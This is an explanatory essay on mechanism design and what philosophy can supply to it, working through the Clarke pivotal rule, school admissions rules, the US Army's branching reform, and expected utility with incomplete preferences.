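# Formalising human values and agency for mechanism design: what philosophy can and cannot supply

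## What must a mechanism designer assume about people and about what is good?

Mechanism design is the part of economics that studies how to choose the rules of auctions, votes, school admissions and other social systems so that people acting on their own aims bring about a good result. Most economic theory is used to predict what people will do in existing institutions. Maskin (2007), in his Nobel prize lecture *Mechanism Design*, called the field the "engineering" side of economic theory, in which the designer instead begins with a social goal and asks whether some institution could attain it and what form that institution would take. Leonid Hurwicz founded it with papers in 1960 and 1972, and economists have since used it to analyse auctions, the regulation of monopolies and the financing of public works.

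A mechanism designer has to state formally what the participants value, what their agency consists in (their capacity to form aims and bring them about), how they decide, and what makes an outcome good for all of them together. Philosophers disagree about each of these, so the designer has a practical as well as a theoretical reason to ask how much philosophy can supply and how much can be done without it.

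### The basic concepts

A mechanism is a set of rules that fixes what each participant may do or report and which outcome follows. *Mechanism Design Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007) explains that Hurwicz thought of it as a communication system. Each participant sends a message, such as a bid or a vote, and a rule settled in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. If *n* participants send messages *m*₁, …, *m*ₙ, the outcome is *g*(*m*₁, …, *m*ₙ), where *g* is the designer's rule.

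A participant's type is the information that the participant has and the designer lacks, usually what the participant wants and how much. A social choice function *f* specifies the desired outcome for every possible combination of types. A designer who knew the types could choose that outcome directly. Maskin remarks that a government that knew which public goods were best could simply pass a law providing them. Because the designer does not know the types, he or she has to find a rule *g* under which the messages people send lead to the outcome that *f* specifies.

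Whether they do depends on how people behave, which the designer models as an equilibrium. A strategy is a plan that gives a message for each type a participant might have. In an equilibrium, no participant can gain by changing his or her own strategy while the others keep to theirs. Some strategies meet the stronger condition of being best for a participant whatever the others do, and economists call these dominant. In a direct mechanism, the message is a report of one's type, true or false. A direct mechanism is strategy-proof if honest reporting is a dominant strategy for everyone.

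The revelation principle shows that a designer loses nothing by studying only direct mechanisms, in which each participant reports a type, even though real institutions involve haggling, several rounds of bidding and so on. Given any equilibrium of any mechanism, the designer can build a direct mechanism that works out the message each reported type would have sent in that equilibrium and applies the old rule to those messages. If someone could gain by lying about their type in the new mechanism, they could have gained in the old one by sending another type's message, so the old situation would not have been an equilibrium. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium of the direct mechanism, and it produces the same outcome as before.

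The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives an example. A seller and a buyer each privately value an object at some amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. Each names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium both shade their prices: over most of the range, a seller with value *w* asks 2*w*/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value *v* bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12. A seller at 0.3 asks 0.45, a buyer at 0.6 bids about 0.48, and they trade at about 0.47. In the direct version, they would report 0.3 and 0.6, the designer would do the shading for them, and they would trade at the same price. In this equilibrium the pair trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 0.25, so some worthwhile trades fail. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism with voluntary participation can capture all the gains from trade.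 The principle matters most for negative results like this one, because they could prove it for every conceivable mechanism by checking only the direct ones.

### Three neighbours and a park

Suppose three neighbours are considering building a park that would cost them 90 in total, or 30 each. The park is worth 70 to the first neighbour, 20 to the second and 15 to the third. These values add up to 105, more than the cost, so on the usual economic criterion the neighbours should build it. After each pays 30, however, their net values are +40, −10 and −15, which sum to +15.

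Only the neighbour concerned knows each of these figures, and the obvious ways of asking for them go wrong. Suppose each neighbour pays in proportion to the value he or she reports. With honest reports the first would pay 60, but by claiming a value of 56 instead of 70 he would still get the park and pay only about 55. If all three understate their values in this way, the reports may total less than 90 and the park will not be built. If instead the shares stay equal and the neighbours build whenever the reported net values have a positive sum, the third neighbour can stop the park by claiming to lose 41 from it. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) shows that a majority vote is strategy-proof, but such a vote takes no account of how much anyone gains or loses. Here it would reject the park by two votes to one.

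According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, economists generally believed until about 1970 that problems of this kind had no efficient solution, because people would not reveal what a public good was worth to them. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves then found one, building on an idea of William Vickrey's. Under the pivotal rule, also called the Clarke rule, each neighbour reports a net value, and the park goes ahead if the reports sum to more than zero. Anyone whose report changes the decision also pays a charge equal to the net loss this imposes on the others, as measured by their reports. Everyone else pays only their ordinary share of the cost.

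| Neighbour | Value | Cost share | Net value | Others' net values, summed | Charge | Final position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70 | 30 | +40 | −25 | 25 | +15 |
| Second | 20 | 30 | −10 | +25 | 0 | −10 |
| Third | 15 | 30 | −15 | +30 | 0 | −15 |

Without the first neighbour's report, the sum would be −25 and there would be no park. His report changes the result, so he pays 25. Neither of the other two reports changes the result, because the sum is still positive if either one is left out.

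Honesty is each neighbour's best policy. The others' reports sum to −25 for the first neighbour, so any report above 25 gets the park built and he is charged 25, which leaves him 15 better off than without it. Any lower report leaves him at zero. He cannot reduce the charge by understating his value, because its size depends only on the others' reports. The second neighbour would rather have no park, but to stop it she would have to report −25 or less. She would then be charged 25 for changing the result, whereas the park leaves her only 10 worse off. The third would have to pay 30 to avoid a loss of 15.

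A neighbour can do no better than report honestly, even if the others do not. Let the neighbour's true net value be *v* and let the others' reports sum to *S*. If *S* is positive, the park goes ahead by default; accepting it yields *v*, and blocking it yields −*S*. If *S* is zero or negative, the default is no park; accepting that yields 0, and securing the park yields *v* + *S*. In both cases the neighbour does better with the park exactly when *v* + *S* is positive, and an honest report of *v* produces the park in exactly those cases.

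The 25 has to leave the group, and since the park creates a surplus of only 15, the three neighbours together end up 10 worse off than if they had never considered it. The sum of +15 is right only if one also counts whoever receives the charge. Returning the money to the neighbours would give them a reason to misreport their values. If they split it three ways, the second could report −24 instead of −10; the park would still go ahead, the first neighbour's charge would rise from 25 to 39, and the second's share of it would rise from about 8 to 13. Osborne and Rubinstein cite a general result that no strategy-proof rule that builds exactly when the values have a positive sum can make the payments balance in every case. Not everyone would accept the charges as fair, either. If the second neighbour's net value had been −30, the park would not have been built, but she and the third neighbour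 would still have owed 25 and 10 respectively.

### What the designer has taken as given

Every step above was valid, but only because four things were in place before the reasoning began.

The most visible of these assumptions is that each neighbour values the park at some amount of money. Osborne and Rubinstein define a net value of +40 to mean that the person is indifferent between having no park and having the park while paying 40 more. This presupposes that such a figure exists, that it does not change as the person grows richer or poorer, and that it depends only on the person's own interests. The standard model then adds money to value, a form of preference that economists call quasilinear. Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, describes money as a "yardstick" for how much one option is preferred to another, and acknowledges that this is an assumption,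 though he considers it reasonable in many circumstances. The assumption matters because if people can only rank options, at least three options could win, and any ranking is allowed, then the only strategy-proof rule is one under which a single person always gets his or her favourite. Allan Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved this in the 1970s, and payments are one of the main ways to avoid the problem. For goods that people do not naturally price, *A fair pivotal mechanism for nonpecuniary public goods* presents the objection that the quasilinear assumption is false and the Clarke rule therefore inappropriate, and proposes to repair the rule by making the charge depend on chance.

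A second input is the set of participants. The formal problem starts with individuals 1 to *n*, so the designer must already have decided who they are. Suppose the park would also bring noise worth −20 to a person across the street who pays no share of the cost. If that person is included, the sum falls from +15 to −5 and the park should not go ahead. The designer must also decide where one agent ends and another begins. If the first neighbour is really a couple who share the house, each with a net value of +20, the sum is unchanged. But each now faces others whose values sum to −5, so each pays 5, and the household's charge drops from 25 to 10. The mathematics does not determine whether a household, a firm or a child is one participant with aims of its own, several, or none.

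A designer must also assume something about how participants decide. The pivotal rule assumes little by the standards of the field, since a neighbour needs no beliefs about the others to see that honesty is best. But the neighbour does have to see it, and Osborne and Rubinstein concede that the rule is not very transparent and that people need time or experience to be persuaded. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of attempts to design mechanisms by machine learning, stresses that people often follow rules of thumb, weigh losses more heavily than gains and respond to how a choice is framed.

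The proof also covers only one person changing a report at a time. If the second and third neighbours both report −50, the park fails and neither pays anything, because either report alone is enough to stop it. They end up at zero instead of −10 and −15. Their false reports form an equilibrium, since neither can do better by changing only their own report. Whether to expect this outcome depends on whether people ask "what should I do?" or "what should we do?" Philosophers have defended theories of rational choice based on the second question, which they call team reasoning. Philippe van Basshuysen, in a doctoral thesis on the philosophy of economic design, finds that such non-classical theories conflict with mechanism design.

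Bayesian mechanism design makes stronger assumptions about how people decide. It assumes that participants hold probabilities about one another's types and maximise their expected utility, where utility is a number that is higher for options a person prefers. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed in 1979 that under these assumptions the payments can balance after all. A designer can rely on this result only where people do form such probabilities and act on them.

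The last input is the claim that the good outcome is the one with the largest total. Maskin says only that people often invoke this criterion for public goods. He notes that the standard varies with the setting, since a seller at auction may want revenue and an electorate may want the candidate who would beat every rival head to head. In the park example, maximising the total leaves two of the three neighbours worse off. One could require instead that nobody lose. But the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reports a result by George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite that, when taking part is voluntary and the decision must be unanimous, the chance of funding a public project tends to zero as the group grows. In some cases this happens even when everyone knows that all could be better off with the project.

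Osborne and Rubinstein give an example that casts more doubt on the total itself. Two wealthy people would benefit slightly from a project and, because they are wealthy, would each pay 100 for it. Ninety-nine poor people would suffer significantly but could each offer only 1 to prevent it. The sum is +101, so the project goes ahead, and since neither wealthy person changes the result alone, neither pays a charge. I think most readers will agree that the mistake is using one number for two purposes. Willingness to pay is a good predictor of what a person will report, and the proof that honesty is best requires nothing more. But adding the numbers up to find the best outcome requires that they also measure how much good the project does each person, and the proof doesn't support that assumption. Whether any defensible total exists is a problem in the theory of aggregation, which has well-known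 limits of its own.

Mechanism design does not explain where these inputs come from, and its practitioners acknowledge this. The Nobel committee's *Popular information* on the 2007 prize describes the predictions as holding for given assumptions about participants' preferences and beliefs. Maskin likewise starts after someone has chosen the goal. This division of labour is sensible as long as someone is working out where the inputs come from.

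### Three senses of "formalise"

People use "formalise" for three different achievements, and whether philosophy can supply the inputs in formal terms depends on which one they mean.

Formalising a value can achieve three things. The first is to state an idea precisely enough to show what counts as an instance of it and what follows from it, as the definitions of net value by indifference and of strategy-proofness do. The second is to measure the thing in practice, for actual people and without too much effort or expense. The pivotal rule does this in a way, but the reports are good measurements only if the neighbours decide as the theory supposes. Tacchetti and colleagues point out problems with other methods: what people say they prefer may not match what their behaviour reveals, and attempts to reconstruct a person's utility function from behaviour can fail to single one out. The third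 is to justify the formal object as the right thing to aim at, which no amount of precision or data can do. One could know all three neighbours' values to the penny and still have no reason to think that they ought to pursue the largest total.

Success in one sense does not guarantee success in the others. In the park example, the revenue from the charge is precise and easy to measure, but nobody would propose it as the purpose of a park. Good relations among the neighbours would be easy to defend as an aim, but they are hard to define exactly and even harder to measure.

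Tacchetti and colleagues describe an experiment that shows the same separation in a real design. People who started with unequal amounts of money played a game in which they could pay into a common fund, and a neural network learned a rule for sharing out the fund that would win as many of the players' votes as possible. That objective is exact, and the researchers could measure it by holding votes, in which the learned rule beat the alternatives they had devised. But they recruited the players from a crowdsourcing platform and counted votes by simple majority, which Tacchetti and colleagues acknowledge risks overriding minorities with legitimate views. Collecting more votes of the same kind would not have addressed that risk.

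Researchers disagree about how serious the gap is. Some think present theory is already enough for useful design, and they can point to auctions and regulatory schemes that it has improved or explained. Tacchetti and colleagues hope that learning from people's actual choices will extend it, though they describe that work as largely proof of concept. Hitzig (2019) is more troubled, and in *The normative gap* she uses the redesign of Boston's school assignment to argue that a formal design can implement an elaborate theory of justice, with objectives that differ from the policymakers' own goals, and can make the policy harder for the people concerned to criticise on moral grounds. Others go further and see the missing philosophy as a serious obstacle to designing institutions well.

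## What has been formalised with success, and what did the formal version leave out?

School admissions are a good test of these views. Economists have formalised the problem about as completely as any in public policy, cities have adopted their rules, and Hitzig built her criticism on it. Each school has a fixed number of places and a priority order over the pupils, which the authorities may base on where a pupil lives, whether a sibling already attends, or a lottery. Each family submits a ranking of schools. Families do not pay for places, so the designer cannot make honesty worthwhile through charges like those the pivotal rule uses for the neighbours' park.

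### Two rules for assigning places

A pupil has justified envy if she prefers another pupil's school to her own and has higher priority at that school than the other pupil does. An assignment is stable if no pupil has justified envy and no pupil prefers an unfilled place to her own assignment. It is efficient if no other assignment would make one pupil better off without making another worse off. Under a strategy-proof rule, a family can never gain by misreporting its ranking.

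Until 2005 Boston used a rule that economists call immediate acceptance:

1. Every pupil applies to the school at the top of her list. Each school admits its applicants in order of priority until it is full, and these admissions are final.
2. Every pupil still without a place applies to the second school on her list, which admits applicants in order of priority if it has places left.
3. The remaining pupils go on down their lists in the same way until everyone has a place or has run out of schools.

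Deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, keeps admissions provisional until the end:

1. Every pupil applies to the school at the top of her list. Each school provisionally keeps its highest-priority applicants, up to the number of its places, and rejects the others.
2. Every rejected pupil applies to the next school on her list. That school compares the new applicants with those it was keeping, keeps the highest-priority pupils from the whole group and rejects the rest.
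3. The second step repeats until no rejected pupil has a school left to try. The provisional admissions then become final.

Suppose schools a, b and c have one place each. Pupil 1 ranks them b, a, c, while pupils 2 and 3 both rank them a, b, c. School a gives priority to pupil 1, then 3, then 2. School b gives priority to pupil 2, then 1, then 3. School c's order makes no difference, because everyone ranks it last.

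Under deferred acceptance, pupil 1 applies to b, and pupils 2 and 3 apply to a. School a keeps pupil 3 and rejects pupil 2, who applies to b and displaces pupil 1. Pupil 1 then applies to a and displaces pupil 3. Pupil 3 applies to b, where pupil 2 has priority over her, and ends up at c. The result is 1a, 2b, 3c. There are only six ways to fill the three places, so one can check them all.

| Assignment | Justified envy | Efficient? |
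|---|---|---|
| 1a, 2b, 3c | None | No: pupils 1 and 2 would both gain by swapping |
| 1b, 2a, 3c | Pupil 3 at a | Yes |
| 1b, 2c, 3a | Pupil 2 at b | Yes |
| 1c, 2b, 3a | Pupil 1 at a | Yes |
| 1c, 2a, 3b | Pupil 1 at a and b, pupil 3 at a | Yes |
| 1a, 2c, 3b | Pupils 1 and 2 at b | No: pupils 1 and 3 would both gain by swapping |

No assignment in the table is both stable and efficient, so no rule can guarantee both in every case. Deferred acceptance always produces a stable assignment, and in this example that means nobody gets their first choice. If pupils 1 and 2 swapped schools, both would have their first choice and pupil 3 would still be at c. But pupil 3 would then have justified envy at a, where she has priority over pupil 2.

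Her complaint does not obviously justify blocking the swap, since respecting her priority does her no good. Top trading cycles, another strategy-proof rule, lets pupils exchange priorities. Pupil 1 has top priority at a and pupil 2 has top priority at b, so they trade, and each gets her favourite. A city choosing between the two rules has to decide whether a pupil may trade away a priority when the trade passes over the next pupil in line. Van Basshuysen judges that fairness matters more morally than efficiency in one setting where the two conflict.

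The old Boston rule did worse on stability, and pupils could also lose by reporting truthfully. If all three pupils report truthfully, pupil 1 gets b and pupil 3 gets a in the first round. Pupil 2, rejected by a, then finds b full, although she has the highest priority there, and ends up at c. She would have got b if she had ranked it first. Pupil 1 would then have gone to c despite her top priority at a, unless she had ranked a first herself. If pupil 1 ranks a first and pupil 2 ranks b first, the result is 1a, 2b, 3c, the same as under deferred acceptance.

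### What Boston gained

Atila Abdulkadiroğlu and Tayfun Sönmez described the faults of Boston's old school admissions rule in a 2003 paper. In *Minimalist Market Design*, Sönmez (2023) recounts that the Boston Globe ran a story on the paper, officials at Boston Public Schools worked with economists, and the city changed to deferred acceptance in 2005. England banned the old Boston rule in 2007, and Chicago reformed its admissions in 2009. Sönmez counts both as outside support for the paper's diagnosis.

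The main gain was that families no longer needed to guess what other families would do. Under deferred acceptance, pupil 2 can safely apply to school a first, because school b will still consider her on equal terms if a rejects her. Greenberg, Pathak and Sönmez (2021), in *Mechanism Design meets Priority Design*, point to a growing literature on how rules that reward strategy harm people who do not strategise and people who try to but make mistakes. The change also made families' lists better evidence of what they want, though some people misreport their preferences even when they cannot gain by it.

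The change hurt pupils who had benefited from other people's honesty. In the example, pupil 3 got her first choice under the old rule if everyone was honest, but she gets her last choice under the new one. One defence of that result is that pupil 1 had a better claim to the place at school a. That defence depends on the priority order being justified, and both rules take the order as given. Neither rule can improve school c either, and some pupil is assigned there in every row of the table.

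### Where the priorities come from

Suppose the authorities swap pupils 2 and 3 in school a's ranking, so that its order is 1, 2, 3. Deferred acceptance now assigns pupil 1 to b, pupil 2 to a and pupil 3 to c. Pupil 3 still wants a just as much, but her envy is no longer justified under the definition. Deferred acceptance produces a stable assignment under each order, and the second assignment is also efficient. If the ranking is based on distance from home, whether envy is justified depends on which family could afford to live nearby.

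Hitzig argues that the design put an ideal theory into effect in a city with pressing non-ideal problems. She relies on political philosophers' distinction between ideal theory, which describes what justice would require if people complied with its principles and circumstances were favourable, and non-ideal theory, which asks what to do in a society that already contains injustice. Boston was a case for non-ideal theory. In 1974 a federal court had found that the city deliberately segregated its schools, and school assignment had been a question of racial as well as distributive justice ever since. Hitzig also draws on performativity, the idea from economic sociology that an economic theory can help bring about the arrangements it describes.

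The normative gap arises here because a policymaker may want schools that are less divided by race and income, while the mechanism is designed for stability and strategy-proofness. Both properties are worth having, but a city can achieve them perfectly and leave its schools as divided as before. Hitzig also worries about depoliticisation. A parent who objects to the result on moral grounds may learn only that it contains no justified envy, which means that no child was refused a place at a preferred school while a child with lower priority there was admitted.

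This has less force if the comparison is with the old rule, which gave parents no better grounds for argument because a rejection could be due to a neighbour's clever guess. Under deferred acceptance, officials can tell a family that every pupil admitted to the school had higher priority, and the family can check this and ask why the priorities are as they are. In that respect the formal version makes the political question easier to identify. But somebody has to present the priorities as a choice, and economists have less to offer on what that choice should be. Dworczak (2024), who works on mechanism design himself, argues in *Inequality and Market Design* that the field has not done enough to meet the need for a comprehensive theory of design that takes inequality into account.

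### Advice without a complete ethics

Two years before Hitzig's paper, Li (2017) asked in *Ethics and Market Design* how economists should deal with ethics when nobody has a complete ethical theory to give them. He starts from a simple model in which a function *f* maps each design in the set *D* of possible designs to its consequence in the set *C*. A second function, *v*, gives the overall moral verdict. Economists could then study *f* and leave *v* to ethics.

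Economists usually fill in *v* with preference utilitarianism, the view that satisfying people's preferences is all that matters and that more total satisfaction is better. Li says this view is not obviously true, though he does not claim it is false. In a survey of philosophers at 99 leading departments, 24 per cent accepted consequentialism, the broader family of views that includes preference utilitarianism. Economists do not always act on the view either. Li observes that Stanford's economics department lets graduate students choose offices in turn, although an auction would reveal how strongly each of them cares. He suggests that an auction could damage the egalitarian norms of a shared office.

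Li also advises against waiting for a better theory. Engineers have made great progress on bridges without first settling the foundations of ethics, which philosophers may never settle. He proposes adding a function *g* between *f* and *v*. It takes a design and its consequence and returns an intermediate judgement, such as that the design is efficient and protects the winner's privacy but treats two equal bidders differently. Most ethical theories give weight to some properties of this kind, though the weights differ. Economists can define the properties and prove which of them are compatible, and policymakers apply *v* to the result. Li calls this informed neutrality between reasonable ethical positions.

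He illustrates it with an invented conversation about an auction. Bidder A is likely to value the object more than bidder B, and the seller can raise more revenue by letting B win with a slightly lower bid, since this forces A to compete harder. The policymaker asks whether that is fair. The neutral economist replies that A must now bid 110 to beat B's 100, so the rule does not treat equals equally. The economist adds that the rule also brings the bidders' expected gains closer together, so the policymaker has to say which kind of fairness he meant.

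The table of six school assignments is advice of the same sort. It doesn't settle whether stability matters more than efficiency, but it would show a policymaker who thought she was morally obliged to provide both that she was mistaken, because nobody can be obliged to do the impossible. Li himself draws this moral conclusion about school choice, and it requires very little moral theory.

Informed neutrality helps less with properties that nobody has formalised. Li accepts that economists without explicit criteria will fall back on familiar ones such as revenue or total welfare, and he lists protection from exploitation, privacy, transparency and individual liberty among the properties that need more work. He also wants formal definitions to avoid "too much violence" to the ordinary meanings of words, and the "justified" in justified envy is a fair example of the danger. A policymaker who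 chooses from a list of formal properties cannot choose desegregation if it isn't on the list, so whether an economist is neutral depends partly on who drew up the list.

### The reform of the US Army's branches

In Sönmez's minimalist market design, the economist first works out what the people who run and use an institution want it to do, often from its history. The economist states these objectives as axioms, which are exact conditions that a rule either meets or fails, and then checks whether the present rule meets them. If it fails, the economist identifies the parts of the rule that cause the failure and replaces only those. *Redesigning the US Army's Branching Process* (Greenberg, Pathak and Sönmez, 2024) describes the first deliberate test of the method from start to finish.

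Each year the Army assigns thousands of graduating cadets to branches such as infantry, aviation or military intelligence. Before 2006, cadets chose in order of merit, based on their academic, physical and military performance. The Army was losing too many junior officers, so in 2006 it began giving cadets at West Point, its military academy, priority for a quarter of the places in each branch if they offered to serve three extra years. Some in the Army objected that low-ranked cadets could now "buy" a branch ahead of higher-ranked ones. In 2012 the Army started a pilot in which each branch sorted cadets into three tiers by how well they suited it. The tiers were initially meant to help cadets find a suitable branch, and the Army did not place tier above merit in the priority order until the class of 2020.

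Cadets ranked only the branches and ticked a box beside any for which they were willing to serve longer. The Army therefore could not know whether a cadet would rather have her favourite branch with three extra years or her second choice without them. For the class of 2020, it used deferred acceptance to assign branches, giving volunteers higher priority, and decided afterwards which of them would serve longer. Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof when people rank everything they might receive, but the cadets had not done so, and the Army's mechanism was not strategy-proof.

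Greenberg and colleagues give an example with one branch, one ordinary place, one place open to the incentive and three cadets numbered in order of merit. Suppose that cadets 2 and 3 volunteer to serve longer, cadet 1 does not, and volunteers have priority over non-volunteers regardless of merit. Cadets 2 and 3 take the two places. The rule then assigns the extra years to the lowest-ranked volunteers first, so cadet 3 serves longer and cadet 2 does not. Cadet 1 has therefore lost her place to cadet 2, who ranks below her and serves no extra years.

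West Point's leaders saw the danger and ran a trial assignment, after which cadets had six days to change their choices. One cadet wrote in a survey that the trial had "just created chaos" and panicked people into volunteering. Even so, cadets who needed no extra priority ended up owing extra years nearly four times as often as under the 2006 rule.

The new design rests on five axioms:

- No cadet receives an assignment that is worse for her than having none. (A West Point graduate in the class of 2018 who left early owed the government $236,052.)
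- No place stays empty if a cadet without a branch would take it for the normal length of service.
- No cadet prefers another's branch and length of service to her own while having higher basic priority at that branch.
- An offer to serve longer improves a cadet's priority exactly as much as Army policy says, and only for the places set aside for this.
- Honest reporting is always a cadet's best policy.

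Greenberg and colleagues prove that exactly one rule satisfies all five. Under this rule, cadets rank combinations of branch and length of service, for example aviation first, infantry second and aviation with three extra years third. They make offers starting from the top of their lists, and each branch reconsiders all the offers it has received so far. It fills its ordinary places by basic priority and the rest by the priority that takes longer service into account. In the three-cadet example, cadet 1 gets the ordinary place, cadet 2 gets the other and serves longer, and cadet 3 gets neither.

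The Army had turned down similar ideas before. In *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), a later version of the manuscript, Sönmez recalls that officers dismissed a 2011 proposal by Switzer, which changed a policy unrelated to the faults Switzer had found. The Army also rejected a narrower proposal that Sönmez and Switzer made in 2013, because the faults were rare at the time, staff could correct some of them by hand, and ranking combinations looked too complicated. The cadets were less worried about the complication. In a survey of the class of 2020, taken just before they submitted their choices under that year's rule, 50 per cent preferred to rank combinations and 21 per cent preferred the existing form. West Point adopted the new rule for the class of 2021, and the Reserve Officer Training Corps, which trains officers at other universities, has also adopted it.

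All of this evidence comes from the designers, one of whom works at West Point, but anyone can check the proof, and the Army's decision to adopt the rule is good evidence that it recognised the axioms as its own aims. We can't learn from the axioms how many officers stay because of the incentive or turn out to suit their branches. Sönmez and Switzer called the third axiom "fairness" in 2013, but the later paper more carefully uses the Army's own term, "no priority reversal", which implies less.

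The method addresses part of Hitzig's criticism, since objectives that come from the institution are less likely to differ from what its officials want. But it gives most weight to people whose aims the institution already reflects. Greenberg and colleagues name the officers in charge and the cadets as the main stakeholders, and say the approach suits gradual change. If Boston's priorities had favoured the wrong children, an axiom that faithfully represented those priorities would have preserved the mistake.

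The Army was also an unusually easy client to design for. The problem was narrow: one cadet mentioned seventeen branches, which at two lengths of service make only 34 options. People inside the Army still disagreed about how much longer service should count against merit, but the Army could settle this by order, and the designers took its answer as given. For the class of 2021 it raised the share of places open to the incentive from 25 to 35 per cent and gave volunteers in the upper two tiers priority over everyone else. The economists worked out what such changes would do, and the Army chose which to make. Boston had a similarly short list of options but no comparable agreement about the purpose of its schools.

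In both designs, participants only had to rank a few named options, without putting a value on any of them. Even so, the Army model assumes that each cadet can rank every combination, with no ties and no pair she cannot compare.

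## Can a person's values be written down as preferences or a utility function?

A cadet who ranks aviation above infantry and infantry above artillery has not told the Army how strongly she prefers each to the next. Any three decreasing numbers would record her ranking, so averages of such numbers mean nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with two even gambles, one between options numbered 2 and 4 and the other between options numbered 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Renumbering the top option from 5 to 10 keeps the ranking the same but raises the second average to 5. A designer who has to choose between risky policies, or weigh one person's large gain against several small losses, needs numbers that carry more information than a ranking.

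### The expected utility theorem

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed measuring the distances between options with lotteries. Suppose the cadet can choose either infantry for certain or a lottery that gives her aviation with probability *p* and artillery otherwise. If she is indifferent when *p* is 3/4, infantry lies three-quarters of the way from artillery to aviation, so artillery, infantry and aviation get utilities of 0, 0.75 and 1.

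The method works only if her preferences fit together. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem uses four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two options, she finds at least one as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if she finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, she finds C at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
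- Independence: if she finds B at least as good as A, then putting B in place of A as a prize in a lottery, with everything else unchanged, never makes the lottery worse for her.

A person's preferences over a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries on them satisfy these axioms if and only if some function *u* gives each outcome a number such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery, Σ *p*ₖ*u*(*O*ₖ), is the utility of each prize *O*ₖ times its probability *p*ₖ, summed over all the prizes. The function is unique apart from its zero point and its unit, so *u* and *au* + *b*, with *a* positive, describe the same preferences. The cadet's 0, 0.75 and 1 could just as well be 1, 4 and 5. One cadet may therefore find all three branches pleasant while another with identical numbers dreads artillery, and the theorem gives no basis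 for adding their utilities.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived utility numbers from preferences, so the numbers cannot explain or justify those preferences, though people often read more into the result. A cadet who has thought about aviation for years and one who saw a film last week may have the same utility function. Someone with cruel or self-destructive preferences also has one, as long as those preferences are consistent. To treat the function as a record of a person's values, a designer must also assume that the person prefers what she values.

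The theorem also doesn't show that a person ought to obey the axioms. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* presents representation theorems as the most compelling arguments for maximising expected utility, since they derive the principle from plausible constraints on preference. But sensible people violate those constraints. Maurice Allais gave the best-known case in 1953. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, many people would rather have $2,400 for certain than a gamble with 100 tickets, of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. But if the 66 tickets pay nothing under either option, many of the same people prefer 33 chances of $2,500 to 34 chances of $2,400. The first choice implies that 34*u*(2,400) is greater than 33*u*(2,500) + *u*(0), and the second implies the reverse, so no utility function can fit both.

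### Options that a person cannot rank

Completeness causes more trouble than independence when writing down values, because it fails even where there is no risk. It is plausible for investment portfolios, which differ in only a few respects, but much less plausible for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of choosing between making two more people literate and enabling two more people to live to sixty. Completeness holds automatically if a preference is just a disposition to choose, because a person who has to choose will choose something. But if a preference is a judgement about which option is better, she may not have made one, and many philosophers deny that rationality requires her to.

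Not having a preference is different from being indifferent. Suppose a student cannot say that a career in law would be better or worse for her than a career in art. Now suppose the art career improves slightly because it comes with a better studio. If the two careers had been equally good, the improvement would have put art ahead. Yet the student may still be unable to rank the improved art career above law. In symbols, if A ∼ L and A⁺ ≻ A, transitivity requires A⁺ ≻ L, and she does not have that preference. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

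One reply is that she simply doesn't know which career is better. Ruth Chang answers with a case that is hard to explain by ignorance: someone tastes a coffee and a tea, finds neither better, and still finds neither better when one is made slightly more fragrant. Another reply, developed by John Broome, is that "better than" is vague, as "bald" is, and that law and art are a borderline case.

Chang concludes that two things can compare in a fourth way, besides better, worse and equal, which she calls parity. To show that items on a par are still comparable, she imagines Mozart, Michelangelo and a hopelessly bad sculptor. Mozart is clearly more creative than the bad sculptor. If the sculptor improves by small steps until he is as good as Michelangelo, no single step seems big enough to make him incomparable with Mozart. So Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, although neither is better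 and they are not exactly equal. The weakness is that this kind of argument would also show that nobody can go bald by losing one hair at a time. A defender of vagueness can accept each step and reject the conclusion.

A designer can do a good deal without settling that dispute. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, keep the other standard axioms and represent a person by a set of utility functions instead of one. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, give the condition for a finite set of outcomes, where *p* and *q* are lotteries and *U* is the set:

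*p* ≽ *q* if and only if Σ *p*(*x*)*u*(*x*) ≥ Σ *q*(*x*)*u*(*x*) for every *u* in *U*.

The preferences are complete exactly when one function would do the work of the whole set. Suppose the student finds two ways of weighing up a career reasonable, one that stresses security and one that stresses creative work:

| Career | First function | Second function | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
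| Law | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Art | 5 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Slightly better art | 6 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Arts administration | 7 | 5 | 6 |

The better art career beats the original on both functions, so she prefers it. Law beats both art careers on the first function and loses to both on the second, so she has no preference between law and either of them. This reproduces the small-improvement argument. A person with a single utility function that gave weight *w* to the first column and 1 − *w* to the second would instead choose law over the original art career if *w* were above 4/9, and law over the better art career only if *w* were above 5/9. For weights in between, the new studio would change her choice from law to art.

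The repair keeps independence, with some odd results. The student has no preference between arts administration and law, or between arts administration and art. But a coin toss between law and art has expected scores of 7.5 and 6, which are higher than those of arts administration on both functions, so she must prefer the coin toss to the compromise. Some people would find that reasonable and others would find it strange. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* shows that a standard continuity condition guarantees that such a set of functions exists when the space of options has countably many dimensions, but not when it has uncountably many.

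### What the designer loses

Most obviously, the designer loses a unique best option. The designer can rule out the original art career, because the better one scores higher on every utility function, but the student's preferences give no basis for choosing between law and the better art career.

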